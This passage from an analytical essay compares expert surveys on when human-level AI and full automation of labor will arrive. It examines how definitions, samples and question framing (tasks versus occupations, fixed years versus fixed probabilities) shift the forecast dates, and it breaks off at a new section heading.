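This smaller drop has had less scrutiny than the earlier one. Portfolio reports no significance test for it, and the sample was much smaller than in 2023. The six venues were the same, so a change of venues can't be the cause, but the response rate fell from 15% to 10%. The 2024 team says researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented as well, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. Their growing absence would explain the earlier date only if they expected HLMI later than academics do. If they expect it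 sooner, their absence has made the forecast date later, and a survey that reached them would have found a larger drop.

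## Surveys by other groups since 2016

The ESPAI repeatedly surveys one kind of researcher using one definition. Other groups have asked different people different questions, and their results help show how much a date like 2042 depends on AI Impacts' choices. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues counted 19 surveys since 1972 that asked when human-level AI would arrive. Every aggregate forecast was later than 2030, and most fell between 2035 and 2050. Forecasts from 2016 on were later, mostly between 2040 and 2070.

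That move may reflect differences between the surveys rather than growing pessimism. The samples before 2016 drew heavily on enthusiasts for general AI, while more of the surveys from 2016 on sampled mainstream AI researchers. Müller and Bostrom's definition was also much easier to meet than the one AI Impacts adopted.

### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, polled the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society that gives the title to researchers with long, distinguished records. He quoted Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when it would arrive. Of 193 fellows, 80 answered. None chose the next 10 years, 6 chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years and 20 chose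 never.

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* under the title "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He added the last two groups together and concluded that 92.5% of the fellows considered superintelligence to be beyond the foreseeable horizon. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studies AI, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, objected in the same magazine. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked the fellows when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was dangerous, and that someone who expects it in forty years can still be very worried about it.

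His answer options also can't support a claim about the foreseeable horizon, because a fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 and one who expected it in 2500 would both have ticked "more than 25 years".

Etzioni meant his poll to correct Müller and Bostrom's survey, but the two results are compatible. In the 2013 survey, the median answers among the most cited authors were a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2050 and a 50% chance of superintelligence within thirty years after that. Anyone who held those views in 2016 would have expected superintelligence well after 2041 and chosen "more than 25 years", as most of the fellows did. The poll's one new finding is that a quarter of the fellows said never.

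### Experts and non-experts

In 2017, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, surveyed 200 AI researchers, 101 roboticists and 548 readers of a news article about AI. He published the results in *Expert and Non-expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2018). He used Müller and Bostrom's definition of human-level AI, a machine able to do most professions no worse than a typical person. The median year by which respondents gave such a machine a 50% chance of existing was 2061 for the AI researchers, 2065 for the roboticists and 2039 for the readers.

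Non-experts in Walsh's survey expected human-level AI more than twenty years sooner than people in the field did. Walsh concluded that the public might need to lower its expectations. However, the non-experts had chosen to read about AI, so they were not a random sample of the public.

Walsh's 2061 is also the 50% year from the 2016 ESPAI, even though the ESPAI's definition is far stricter. If respondents had weighed the definitions carefully, the two surveys should have produced quite different dates, unless differences between the samples happened to offset the effect of the definitions.

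### Shares of tasks

For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Ross Gruetzemacher, David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee surveyed people who attended three conferences in the summer of 2018, the mainstream ICML and IJCAI and one devoted to human-level AI. They asked what percentage of the tasks that people currently do for pay AI could feasibly automate, rather than asking about every task. The median answer was 21.5% at the time of the survey, 40% in five years and 60% in ten.

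They also asked when AI systems would be able to automate nearly all such tasks. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of reaching 90% of tasks in 25 years (2043) and 99% in 50 years (2068). Respondents therefore expected the step from 90% to 99% to take as long as reaching 90%. This makes sense if the last tasks to be automated are strange and difficult, but it makes any single date from the survey rather arbitrary.

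Rose Hadshar's comparison of timelines, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists Gruetzemacher's survey under 2068, beside 2061 for the 2016 ESPAI and 2060 for Zhang and colleagues. These similar dates don't show a consensus, because Gruetzemacher's respondents gave 2068 for 99% of tasks. Zhang and colleagues asked about something much closer to the 90% threshold, for which Gruetzemacher's respondents gave 2043.

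Attendees of the human-level AI conference gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than attendees of the other two conferences. The groups Müller and Bostrom surveyed had differed in the same direction.

### Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey

In autumn 2019, Zhang and colleagues ran the outside survey closest in design to the ESPAI. They invited all 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018. A technical error left some questionnaires incomplete, so they sent a corrected version in March 2020. Of the 524 people who responded, 214 skipped the forecasting questions, 12 gave probabilities that did not rise over time and 2 gave unintelligible answers. That left 296 forecasters (about 11% of those invited), 289 of whom gave a forecast for human-level AI.

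The survey kept the ESPAI's two question formats, but Zhang and colleagues rewrote the definition. In their version, *human-level machine intelligence* exists when machines can collectively outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

This definition is easier to meet than the ESPAI's. Machines may fail at up to a tenth of tasks, and tasks with no economic relevance don't count. The machines only have to outperform the median worker, and they may cost any amount.

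The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060. To compare this with 2016, Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the first ESPAI with their own method of combining answers, which gave 2058 instead of the original 2061. They found no statistically significant difference between the 2016 and 2019 forecasts and took this as a sign that researchers' views were stable.

That reading doesn't account for the change in definition. Any machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people would also meet the 2019 standard, so a consistent respondent can't give the 2019 event a later date than the 2016 one. Most would give it an earlier date, and judging by Gruetzemacher's respondents, the difference could be decades. Instead, the forecast date was two years later. Perhaps respondents skim the definition and answer a vaguer question about when AI will be roughly as good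 as people. Or perhaps researchers had become more pessimistic since 2016, and the easier definition hid the change.

Zhang and colleagues could check this because they also recontacted the 352 people who had answered in 2016. They asked them about the original, stricter event in its original wording. Eighty-four replied, and 49 of them gave answers that could be matched to their earlier ones. As far as Zhang and colleagues knew, nobody had recontacted respondents for an AI forecast before.

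The group's 50% year moved from 2062 to 2076. Three to three and a half years had passed, so if respondents had still thought human-level AI was the same number of years away, the date would have moved to about 2065. The additional eleven years are consistent with researchers having become less optimistic about how soon it would arrive, which would explain why an easier definition did not produce an earlier date.

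But the change was not statistically significant, and in a group of 49 people, a few large revisions could shift the combined forecast considerably. If these respondents were typical, researchers' forecasts moved later after the 2016 ESPAI and had moved back by the 2022 wave, but the data can't establish that. Zhang and colleagues recommended following a larger group for longer.

The 2019 survey's figure of 2060 is not directly comparable with the ESPAI's 2061 for 2016 and 2060 for 2022, because it dates an easier event. The invited researchers came from the same two conferences, but adding the 2019 figure to the ESPAI series would wrongly seem to confirm that forecasts had not changed in six years. The 2019 figure also comes from a different method of combining answers, and respondents who received fixed years saw 10, 20 and 50 years where the ESPAI gave them 10, 20 and 40. The method of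 combining answers matters less than the definition, since Zhang and colleagues tried both methods on the 2019 answers and got very similar 50% years. The recontacted group's 2076 uses the ESPAI's definition, but these people had already answered once, and few of them responded again.

Forecasts for the survey's narrower milestones mostly moved in the opposite direction from the recontacted group's forecast. Of the 18 milestones that appeared in both 2016 and 2019, respondents put 13 earlier in 2019. The 50% year for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller went from 2059 to 2034, and the forecast for a strong performance in the Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, moved 29 years earlier. These forecasts moved earlier even though the 2019 survey required that someone had reached the milestone and made it public, while the 2016 survey required only that it be feasible.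 Zhang and colleagues suggest that the bestseller forecast reflects advances in language processing based on the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

So researchers had noticed the progress in language by 2019 but did not think it brought human-level AI closer. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant correlation between when individual respondents expected the milestones and when they expected human-level AI, so respondents apparently did not base their forecasts of human-level AI on their forecasts of the milestones.

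### A tournament with superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts and *superforecasters* about AI. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record on shorter-range questions, mostly about geopolitics. In 2022 the institute ran a four-month tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams, with incentives to be accurate and to write persuasive explanations. Hadshar reports the AI results.

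One question asked when a single AI system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn an old Atari game within 100 hours of play. The median expert said 2046 and the median superforecaster 2060. About two dozen experts answered, nine of whom specialized in AI.

Forecasters in the tournament also estimated the probability that Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. A survey after the tournament asked them about AGI again, this time defining it as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation of the economy. The results for forecasters who took part in both were as follows.

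| Event | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 45.5% | 21% |
| AI can fully replace human labor, or transforms the economy as deeply, by 2070 | 25% | 13% |

Both groups gave the second event little more than half the probability of the first, even though it had twenty more years to happen. ChatGPT appeared while the later survey was in progress, which should have raised the estimates. The later survey offered no incentives or discussion, and far fewer people had answered the Bostrom question (about a dozen experts and thirty superforecasters), so the difference in definitions may not explain the whole gap. Still, the most natural explanation is that forecasters thought Bostrom would call something AGI long before it could do everyone's job.

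### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is due to run for three years. Its experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists and people from industry, so the median expert answer does not represent AI researchers alone. Superforecasters and a sample of the public answer many of the same questions.

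Unlike the AI Impacts surveys, the panel questions the same people repeatedly. In its first and eighth waves, nine months apart, participants forecast how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rate 7, electricity 8 and the rise of humans 10, the maximum. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. About three quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than a point. Because the same people answered both times, changes in who took part can't explain the higher averages. Comparing two separate samples would not have shown that some people lowered their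 forecasts.

The public's average was 7.25, lower than either group's. In 2017, Walsh had found that non-experts expected human-level AI sooner than experts did, but he asked a different question. His non-experts were also readers of an article on AI, whereas the institute weights its public sample to resemble the US population.

The eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, was also where the panel dated AGI. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

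- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The comparison is with how people performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

A footnote in the same publication instead describes the event as a system beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which would be a stricter standard than the 90th percentile.

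Panelists forecast this event indirectly, by giving the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this would happen, they also forecast the year. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and forecast 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave a probability of 80% and forecast 2047.

The 2050 therefore leaves out the chance that it doesn't happen this century. Suppose a panelist named Omar gives exactly the experts' median answers. His overall probability that the panel agrees by 2050 is 80% of 50%, or 40%. By the same arithmetic he gives it 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. Joining those points with a straight line, he reaches even odds in about 2057 or 2058. (The medians come from different people, so the real panel may contain no Omar, and this is only a rough conversion.)

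Omar's figure of the late 2050s is the better comparison with the ESPAI's 50% year of 2042, because the ESPAI's forecast isn't conditional on HLMI arriving this century. The gap of about fifteen years is surprising because the panel answered sixteen months later, after more progress, and its definition excludes physical work, which HLMI includes. But other parts of the panel's definition are harder to meet, such as the requirement that the system be on sale. The economists and policy researchers may also expect slower progress than computer scientists do.

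Settling the question by panel vote also adds some delay. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 might expect most panelists to acknowledge it only in 2048. A majority could also declare AGI too early, which would make the date earlier. The advantage of a vote is that people can eventually check the forecast.

Answers to questions of this kind are easy to misreport. An early wave described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match. A panelist who predicts that 20% will choose "rapid" is not giving rapid progress a 20% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers objected to how it had treated such answers. The AGI question avoids this problem by asking for the probability of a majority.

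Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI experts and superforecasters had both expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred. These short-term errors give some reason to suspect that both groups' dates for human-level AI are also too late.

### Whether scaling is enough

In 2025 a panel convened by the president of the AAAI surveyed researchers about the future of AI. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports 475 respondents. The most quoted result is that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, as reported in The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. More than 60% also saw a role for symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules and concepts, in any system that approaches human-like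 reasoning.

Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for Yann LeCun, a leading skeptic of large language models, in a story about whether superhuman AI was coming soon. But the respondents gave no dates. Someone who thinks scaling will fail can still expect AGI in 2032 if they think researchers will have found a better method by then. Most respondents (70%) also opposed halting work on AGI, according to TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*. Tech Brew (2025) described another survey in which 51% of researchers agreed that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, also without giving a date.

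What counts as scaling current approaches is also unclear. Todd names four drivers of recent progress: training on more data, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), letting models compute for longer before they answer, and building software around them that lets them act as agents. A respondent who answered "very unlikely" with only the first in mind would be making a much weaker claim than one who was considering all four.

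Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews of 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI. The poll defined AGI for respondents as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. On that definition, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible.

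In the same poll, 54 of the 103 respondents (52.4%) said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, and 68 thought AGI existed or would arrive within five years. These add up to 122, so at least 19 people must have given both answers. Most of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon.

The claim that a fifth of researchers think AGI is already here deserves caution. Even if Cybernews had drawn its 103 respondents at random from the whole field, sampling error would put the true share anywhere from about 14% to 30%. The error could be larger because respondents chose to answer online questions about AI risk. Contributing to a preprint is also a much looser test of expertise than publishing at NeurIPS, and 43.7% of respondents were in Europe.

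The definition is also much less demanding than that of HLMI. It requires a machine to match a well-trained person on a "wide range" of tasks, not every task, and sets no condition on cost. Respondents were far more reserved about a system that would considerably surpass the best experts in many fields. Only 5.9% said that such a system exists, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought it would take a breakthrough.

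### Different definitions, different dates

When the same people give dates for two versions of human-level AI, they usually put the harder one much later. Gruetzemacher's respondents put 90% and 99% of tasks 25 years apart. This pattern doesn't hold between surveys. Walsh's easy definition and the ESPAI's strict one gave the same year, and the panel's definition, which leaves out physical work, gave a later year than the latest ESPAI. The year of the survey and the choice of respondents also affect the result, so adding or subtracting a fixed number of years can't correct for differences in definition.

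Researchers would still disagree even if they shared a definition of human-level AI. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, people with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

The table sets the definitions beside the answers. A year on its own is the one by which respondents gave a 50% chance.

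| Survey | Who answered | What has to happen | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 AAAI fellows | An intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field | More than 25 years: 67.5%; never: 25% |
| Walsh, 2017 | 200 AI researchers | Machines do most professions as well as a typical human | 2061 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | Attendees of three AI conferences | AI can automate 90% of paid tasks, or 99% | 2043, or 2068 |
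| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 289 NeurIPS and ICML authors | Machines beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 49 respondents from 2016 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2076 |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | About two dozen experts | One system passes four specified tests | 2046 |
| ESPAI, 2024 | 1,580 authors at six venues | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 |
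| AAAI panel, 2025 | 475 respondents | Scaling up current approaches produces AGI | Unlikely or very unlikely: 76%; no date asked |
| LEAP, 2026 | Experts in AI, economics and policy | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, 2050 |
| Cybernews, 2026 | 103 authors of AI papers | A system does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | Already exists: 22.3%; within five years: another 43.7% |

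## All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts got its 2042 date by asking about tasks. It asks a smaller, randomly chosen share of respondents about occupations instead, and their answers have not produced a date before 2098 in any of four waves. Because the questions are assigned at random, a difference this large must come from the questions themselves.

### What full automation of labor means

Grace and colleagues call an occupation *fully automatable* when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that for any job "machines could be built" that beat human workers on both quality and cost. The HLMI question's instructions about the advantages of being human and about feasibility also apply to FAOL.

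Respondents who get the FAOL question first estimate when machines will be able to take over four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then think of an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to become fully automatable, and estimate a date for that too. After this, they give dates for all occupations together.

The table sets the two 50% years side by side. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio.

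| Wave | HLMI | FAOL | Gap | Wait for HLMI | Wait for FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years | 45 years | 120 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 38 years | 142 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 24 years | 93 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 18 years | 74 years |

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts has always exceeded fifty years. It has shrunk since 2022, but the two groups may not be coming to agree, because the wait for FAOL was 2.7 times as long as the wait for HLMI in 2016 and 4.1 times as long in 2024.

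The FAOL date has also moved more erratically. It moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, when the HLMI date hardly changed, and then 48 years earlier in 2023. This is partly because the FAOL curve is so flat. In the 2023 forecast, the probability of HLMI rises from 10% to 50% in 20 years (2027 to 2047), while the probability of FAOL takes 79 years (2037 to 2116). If respondents raised all their probabilities by five percentage points, the HLMI date would move two or three years earlier and the FAOL date about ten. The exact year also depends on how the answers are analysed, since fitting a curve to each answer and combining the curves both require judgment, as Adamczewski points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). The FAOL date is therefore not precise to the year, but a shift of a few years would barely change the gap of about 70 years between the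 FAOL and HLMI dates.

### The four named occupations

Respondents expect the four occupations to be automated at very different times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on the 2016 survey, reports a 50% chance of automation by 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for retail salespeople and 2053 for surgeons. Grace and colleagues report that these three dates were later in the 2022 and 2023 surveys than in 2016, while the date for AI researchers ended up earlier.

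Forecasts for surgeons and AI researchers are still much later than those for truck drivers and retail salespeople. Grace and colleagues chart the 2022 and 2023 forecasts for truck drivers and retail salespeople on a scale marked from 2025 to 2035, and those for surgeons and AI researchers on one marked from 2050 to 2150. Few people skipped these questions. AI Impacts reports that the question about AI researchers was the most skipped in the 2023 survey, and 90% of those who saw it answered.

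If the date for surgeons in the 2023 survey was later than 2053, it was also later than 2047, the date other respondents gave for HLMI. Because HLMI covers everything a surgeon does, the forecasts would conflict even for this one job, before any other occupation is considered.

### The case that the answers are inconsistent

The argument that FAOL can't come later than HLMI runs as follows:

1. Every occupation is a task or a bundle of tasks.
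2. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every bundle of tasks better and more cheaply.
3. Therefore, once HLMI is feasible, so is FAOL.
4. Therefore, the probability of FAOL by any given year must be at least as high as the probability of HLMI by that year.

The 2023 forecasts violate the requirement that FAOL be at least as likely as HLMI by any given date, since they give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and FAOL a 50% chance only by 2116. Averaging can't create this violation, because if each respondent's FAOL curve lay on or above their HLMI curve, the average FAOL curve would also lie on or above the average HLMI curve. But each respondent dated only one of the two events, so the survey shows an inconsistency between two random samples of the same population, not within any individual's answers.

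AI Impacts more or less assumes in its question that an occupation is a bundle of tasks, since its definition of FAOL calls an occupation "the task". *The Delegation Divide* (2026), an index of how much work people could hand over to today's AI agents, also treats jobs as bundles of tasks. Two language models rate an occupation's tasks one at a time and flag any task that needs physical presence or depends on in-person trust, care or persuasion.

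A surgeon's responsibility for her patient is a harder case. Deciding whether a fever means another operation and explaining to the family what went wrong are tasks, so HLMI covers them. But a court can also hold her to account, and that is a legal status rather than a task. This status gives no reason to date FAOL later than HLMI, even though one could argue that a machine can't do her job without it, however well it operates. If only a human can have the status, it is an advantage of being human, which the instructions tell both groups of respondents to ignore, as with jury service. If a machine can have it, the obstacle disappears. In practice, though, respondents who picture a surgeon may well count accountability as an obstacle that those who picture "every task" may never think of.

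Machines that can do every task in a job may still be unable to do the job if it consists largely of coordination. A construction foreman orders materials, draws up schedules, inspects work and calms down subcontractors. Machines might do each of these better than he does and still run the site badly, because much of his job is knowing which to do next and remembering what the electrician said earlier in the week. *The Delegation Divide*'s method could miss this, since each request to the model contains a single task.

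Similarly, machines can be cheaper than a person at every task in a job but more expensive for the job as a whole. Suppose a person does ten tasks a day at a cost of $10 each, and ten separate machines could do them for $9 each. The tasks would cost $90 by machine and $100 by person. But if each of the nine handovers from one machine to the next costs $2, the machines' total rises to $108, and employing the person is still cheaper.

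The usual reply is that running the site for a year is itself a task, and so is doing all ten tasks in a day. As long as people do these better or more cheaply than machines, machines can't yet do *every* task and HLMI hasn't arrived. This reply works only if "task" includes long, complicated work. A respondent who takes "task" to mean something short and self-contained, such as transcribing a speech, could put HLMI before FAOL without contradiction.

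Even for that respondent, 69 years is a long time, because machines that beat people at every short task in engineering and robotics would have those decades to help with whatever was still missing. Grace and colleagues allow for this possibility when they write that HLMI seems either to imply FAOL or to suggest that it is close. If anything, the wording of the two definitions also favors an earlier date for FAOL, because HLMI requires that machines *can* do the work, while FAOL requires only that someone *could build* machines to do it.

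### Possible causes

Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what accounts for the gap. According to Portfolio, the 2024 team doesn't know either, but thinks the different definitions and ways of asking may contribute.

Grace and colleagues point out that only the HLMI question included the instruction to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. People who answered about FAOL could allow for wars and collapses, which would make their dates later. This probably explains only a small part of the gap. A straight line between the published points of the 2023 forecast puts HLMI at about 30% by 2037, the year in which FAOL reached 10%. For the missing instruction to explain the whole gap, respondents would have to be extraordinarily pessimistic, seeing a two in three chance that some disaster before 2037 would prevent full automation that would otherwise have arrived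 by then.

The questions about the four occupations may also make FAOL answers later. Someone who has just said 2070 for surgeons can hardly say 2047 for all occupations, whereas someone who gets the HLMI question hasn't committed to a date for surgeons. But this doesn't explain why the dates for surgeons were already later than the HLMI date. Respondents gave those dates before they reached the FAOL question or the prompt about the last job, so something about occupations must have made the answers later before either could have an effect.

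Asking respondents to name one of the last jobs to be automated draws their attention to the word "all". Suppose a respondent thinks of ten occupations that are hard to automate and gives each a 90% chance of being fully automatable by 2060. If the ten are independent, the chance that all of them are is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Real occupations aren't independent, since a breakthrough in one would help with others, so the true figure would be higher. "Every task" is just as strict, but nothing in the HLMI question prompts respondents to look for the hardest task, and many may settle for "nearly every task". In Gruetzemacher's 2018 survey of conference attendees, respondents put 25 years between the automation of 90% and of 99% of paid tasks, so reading "every" a little loosely could make a forecast decades earlier. If respondents do read it loosely, the HLMI date is the one they got wrong, because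 it is too early for the event as defined.

Another possibility is that people think of more obstacles when they imagine a concrete job than when they consider an abstraction. A respondent who pictures a salesperson, for example, might think of customers who can't describe what they want. But concreteness doesn't always produce late dates. Respondents in 2023 gave AI at least an even chance of doing 33 of the 39 narrow tasks within ten years, and those tasks are more concrete than any occupation. Müller and Bostrom's question about professions also produced far earlier dates than the FAOL question, though it covered most professions rather than all and didn't ask respondents to picture a particular job.

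The names of the two events may also affect the answers. "High-level machine intelligence" sounds like software, while "full automation of labor" suggests manual work. Both definitions include physical tasks, but a respondent asked about HLMI could easily forget them. Surgery and wiring a house are both among the distant milestones on Grace and colleagues' chart, so forgetting such tasks would change the forecast.

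Finally, respondents may be thinking about adoption despite the instruction not to. Unlike tasks, jobs involve employers, trade unions and licensing boards. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* misreads FAOL as a question about adoption, and respondents hurrying through a questionnaire could make the same mistake.

The four occupations provide some evidence against this explanation. Driverless trucks have to satisfy road regulators, insurers and unions, while a laboratory would need hardly anyone's permission to replace its own researchers. If respondents were predicting when jobs would be automated in practice, they would probably have given a later date for truck drivers than for AI researchers, but they did the opposite. The comparison is imperfect because machine learning researchers may overrate the difficulty of their own work, and trucking may be much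 easier to automate.

Other forecasts don't settle which of the two dates is closer to what researchers believe. Grace and colleagues compare both dates with several other judgment-based forecasts, whose medians in a 2023 review ranged from 2039 to 2060. The 2023 survey's date for HLMI falls within that range, but its date for FAOL, 2116, is more than fifty years outside it. However, those forecasts were about general or transformative AI, which might arrive while people still outperformed machines in some occupations. The gap is therefore stronger evidence that FAOL is an unusual question than that 2116 is a bad answer to it.

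### An experiment to separate the causes

The random split between HLMI and FAOL is already an experiment, but the two versions differ in several ways at once. To find out which difference matters, a survey would have to vary them separately. It could ask about tasks or occupations, and it could include or omit the no-disruption instruction, the opening questions about specific examples, and the request to name one of the last tasks or jobs to be automated. These four choices give sixteen possible versions of the question.

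The ESPAI is large enough to test that many versions. In 2023, 2,488 people answered one of the two questions, which would leave about 155 for each version. Comparing one half of the sample with the other, about 1,244 people each, would give the average effect of any one choice. If the date for "every task" moved toward the end of the century once respondents had to name one of the last tasks to be automated, the usual HLMI answers would depend a good deal on people overlooking the hard tasks. If occupations still came out decades later with everything else the same, the cause would have to be how people think about jobs.

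Checking whether thoughts of adoption affect the answers requires a different test, because the question already tells respondents to ignore adoption. A survey could ask half of the respondents first when they expect most employers to have replaced people with machines, and then when this will be feasible. Once they can express their doubts about employers and regulators separately, they might give an earlier date for feasibility than the other half. If they did, some of those doubts had probably been affecting the FAOL answers.

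It would also help to ask the same people both questions, in random order, and point out any conflict between their answers. Some would presumably move FAOL earlier because they had missed the connection, and others would move HLMI later because they hadn't considered jobs such as surgery. The survey could ask anyone who kept both dates to name a job that people would still do better than machines in 2100, and to say which part of that job isn't a task.

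## Asking for a probability or asking for a year

In 2023, the typical predicted wait for HLMI was twice as long when the question was asked one way as when it was asked the other. One version gave respondents probabilities and asked for years, and the other gave them years and asked for probabilities. Respondents might have reasons for dating tasks and occupations differently, but it is harder to see why this choice should matter.

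The fixed-probabilities framing also describes 10% as a small chance, 50% as an even chance and 90% as a high chance. The fixed-years framing stops at 40 years for HLMI but at 50 for occupations and narrow tasks. Grace and colleagues say they used 40 by mistake in the 2016 questionnaire and kept it for consistency between waves.

### One curve, two sets of points

Ruth, the imaginary respondent from 2023, gave HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 30 and 90% within 100. Suppose her questionnaire had instead listed 10, 20 and 40 years and asked for the probabilities. If she held the same opinion, her answers should lie on the curve through her original points. With straight lines between those points, she would answer 10%, 30% and about 56%. Only the first answer repeats one of her original points, but her 50% year is still 2053.

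Her second set of answers only narrows the point where her curve passes 50% to between 20 and 40 years out, so a difference of a few years between the two framings would be nothing to worry about.

### The size of the effect

The difference was much larger in 2023. Grace and colleagues report that the chance of HLMI reached 50% 17 years after the survey (2040) in the fixed-probabilities framing and 34 years after (2057) in the fixed-years framing. The published date of 2047 combines the two. The 17-year gap between the framings is larger than the 13 years by which the combined date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

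These figures come from curves fitted to the answers, but the effect is just as visible in the answers themselves. Adamczewski lists the 2023 answers, and the table gives their medians.

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
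| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Medians can be compared across the two halves of the table, even though one lists years and the other probabilities. The median respondent in the fixed-years group gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years, so about half of that group expected to wait at least 40 years for a 50% chance. That makes the group's median wait 40 years, compared with 20 for the fixed-probabilities group. For a 10% chance, the median waits were 10 years and 5 years respectively. The fixed-years group's wait was twice as long at both levels, as it was in the fitted curves.

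For FAOL, the median wait for a 10% chance was 50 years in the fixed-years group and 40 in the fixed-probabilities group. The effect at 50% is harder to measure. The fixed-probabilities group said 70 years, but the typical fixed-years respondent put the chance within 50 years at only 10% and had no opportunity to say when it would reach 50%.

Adamczewski also examines one of the narrower questions, about when machines could take over the job of retail salesperson. The median fixed-years respondent gave this a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group expected the chance to reach 50% by that year or sooner. The median fixed-years respondent gave it a 90% chance by 2073, and more than 85% of the fixed-probabilities group expected the chance to reach 90% before then.

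The fixed-years framing also produced systematically later dates in 2016 and 2022, according to Grace and colleagues. The headline dates for those waves combine the two framings. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives a combined wait of 36.6 years for HLMI, published as 2059. Grace and colleagues explain in their preprint that small changes to the code and data cleaning later moved that date to 2060. Portfolio also gives combined dates for 2024. If the framing had the same proportional effect in 2024 as in 2023, the 2042 date for HLMI would combine a date of about 2050 from the fixed-years framing with one of about 2037 from the other.

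### Why the respondents themselves are not the cause

AI Impacts assigns the framings at random, so any initial difference in opinion between the two groups would be due to chance. In 2023 about 850 people answered the HLMI question in each framing. In groups of that size, chance would hardly ever move the median past the 45th or 55th percentile answer. A jump from 20 years to 40 is almost certainly too large to be due to chance, especially since the effect has appeared in the same direction in three waves.

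Even with random assignment, the groups given each framing could differ if one lost more people than the other. AI Impacts discards answers that are incomplete or make no sense, and some mistakes are easier to make in one framing. But in 2023 it discarded fewer than 8% of the answers about timing, too few to double a median. In 2022, people who had taken part in an earlier survey got the same questions again instead of a new random selection, but those questions had also been selected at random.

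Because every respondent keeps one framing throughout, the survey can't show how much any individual's answers would change.

### What might cause it

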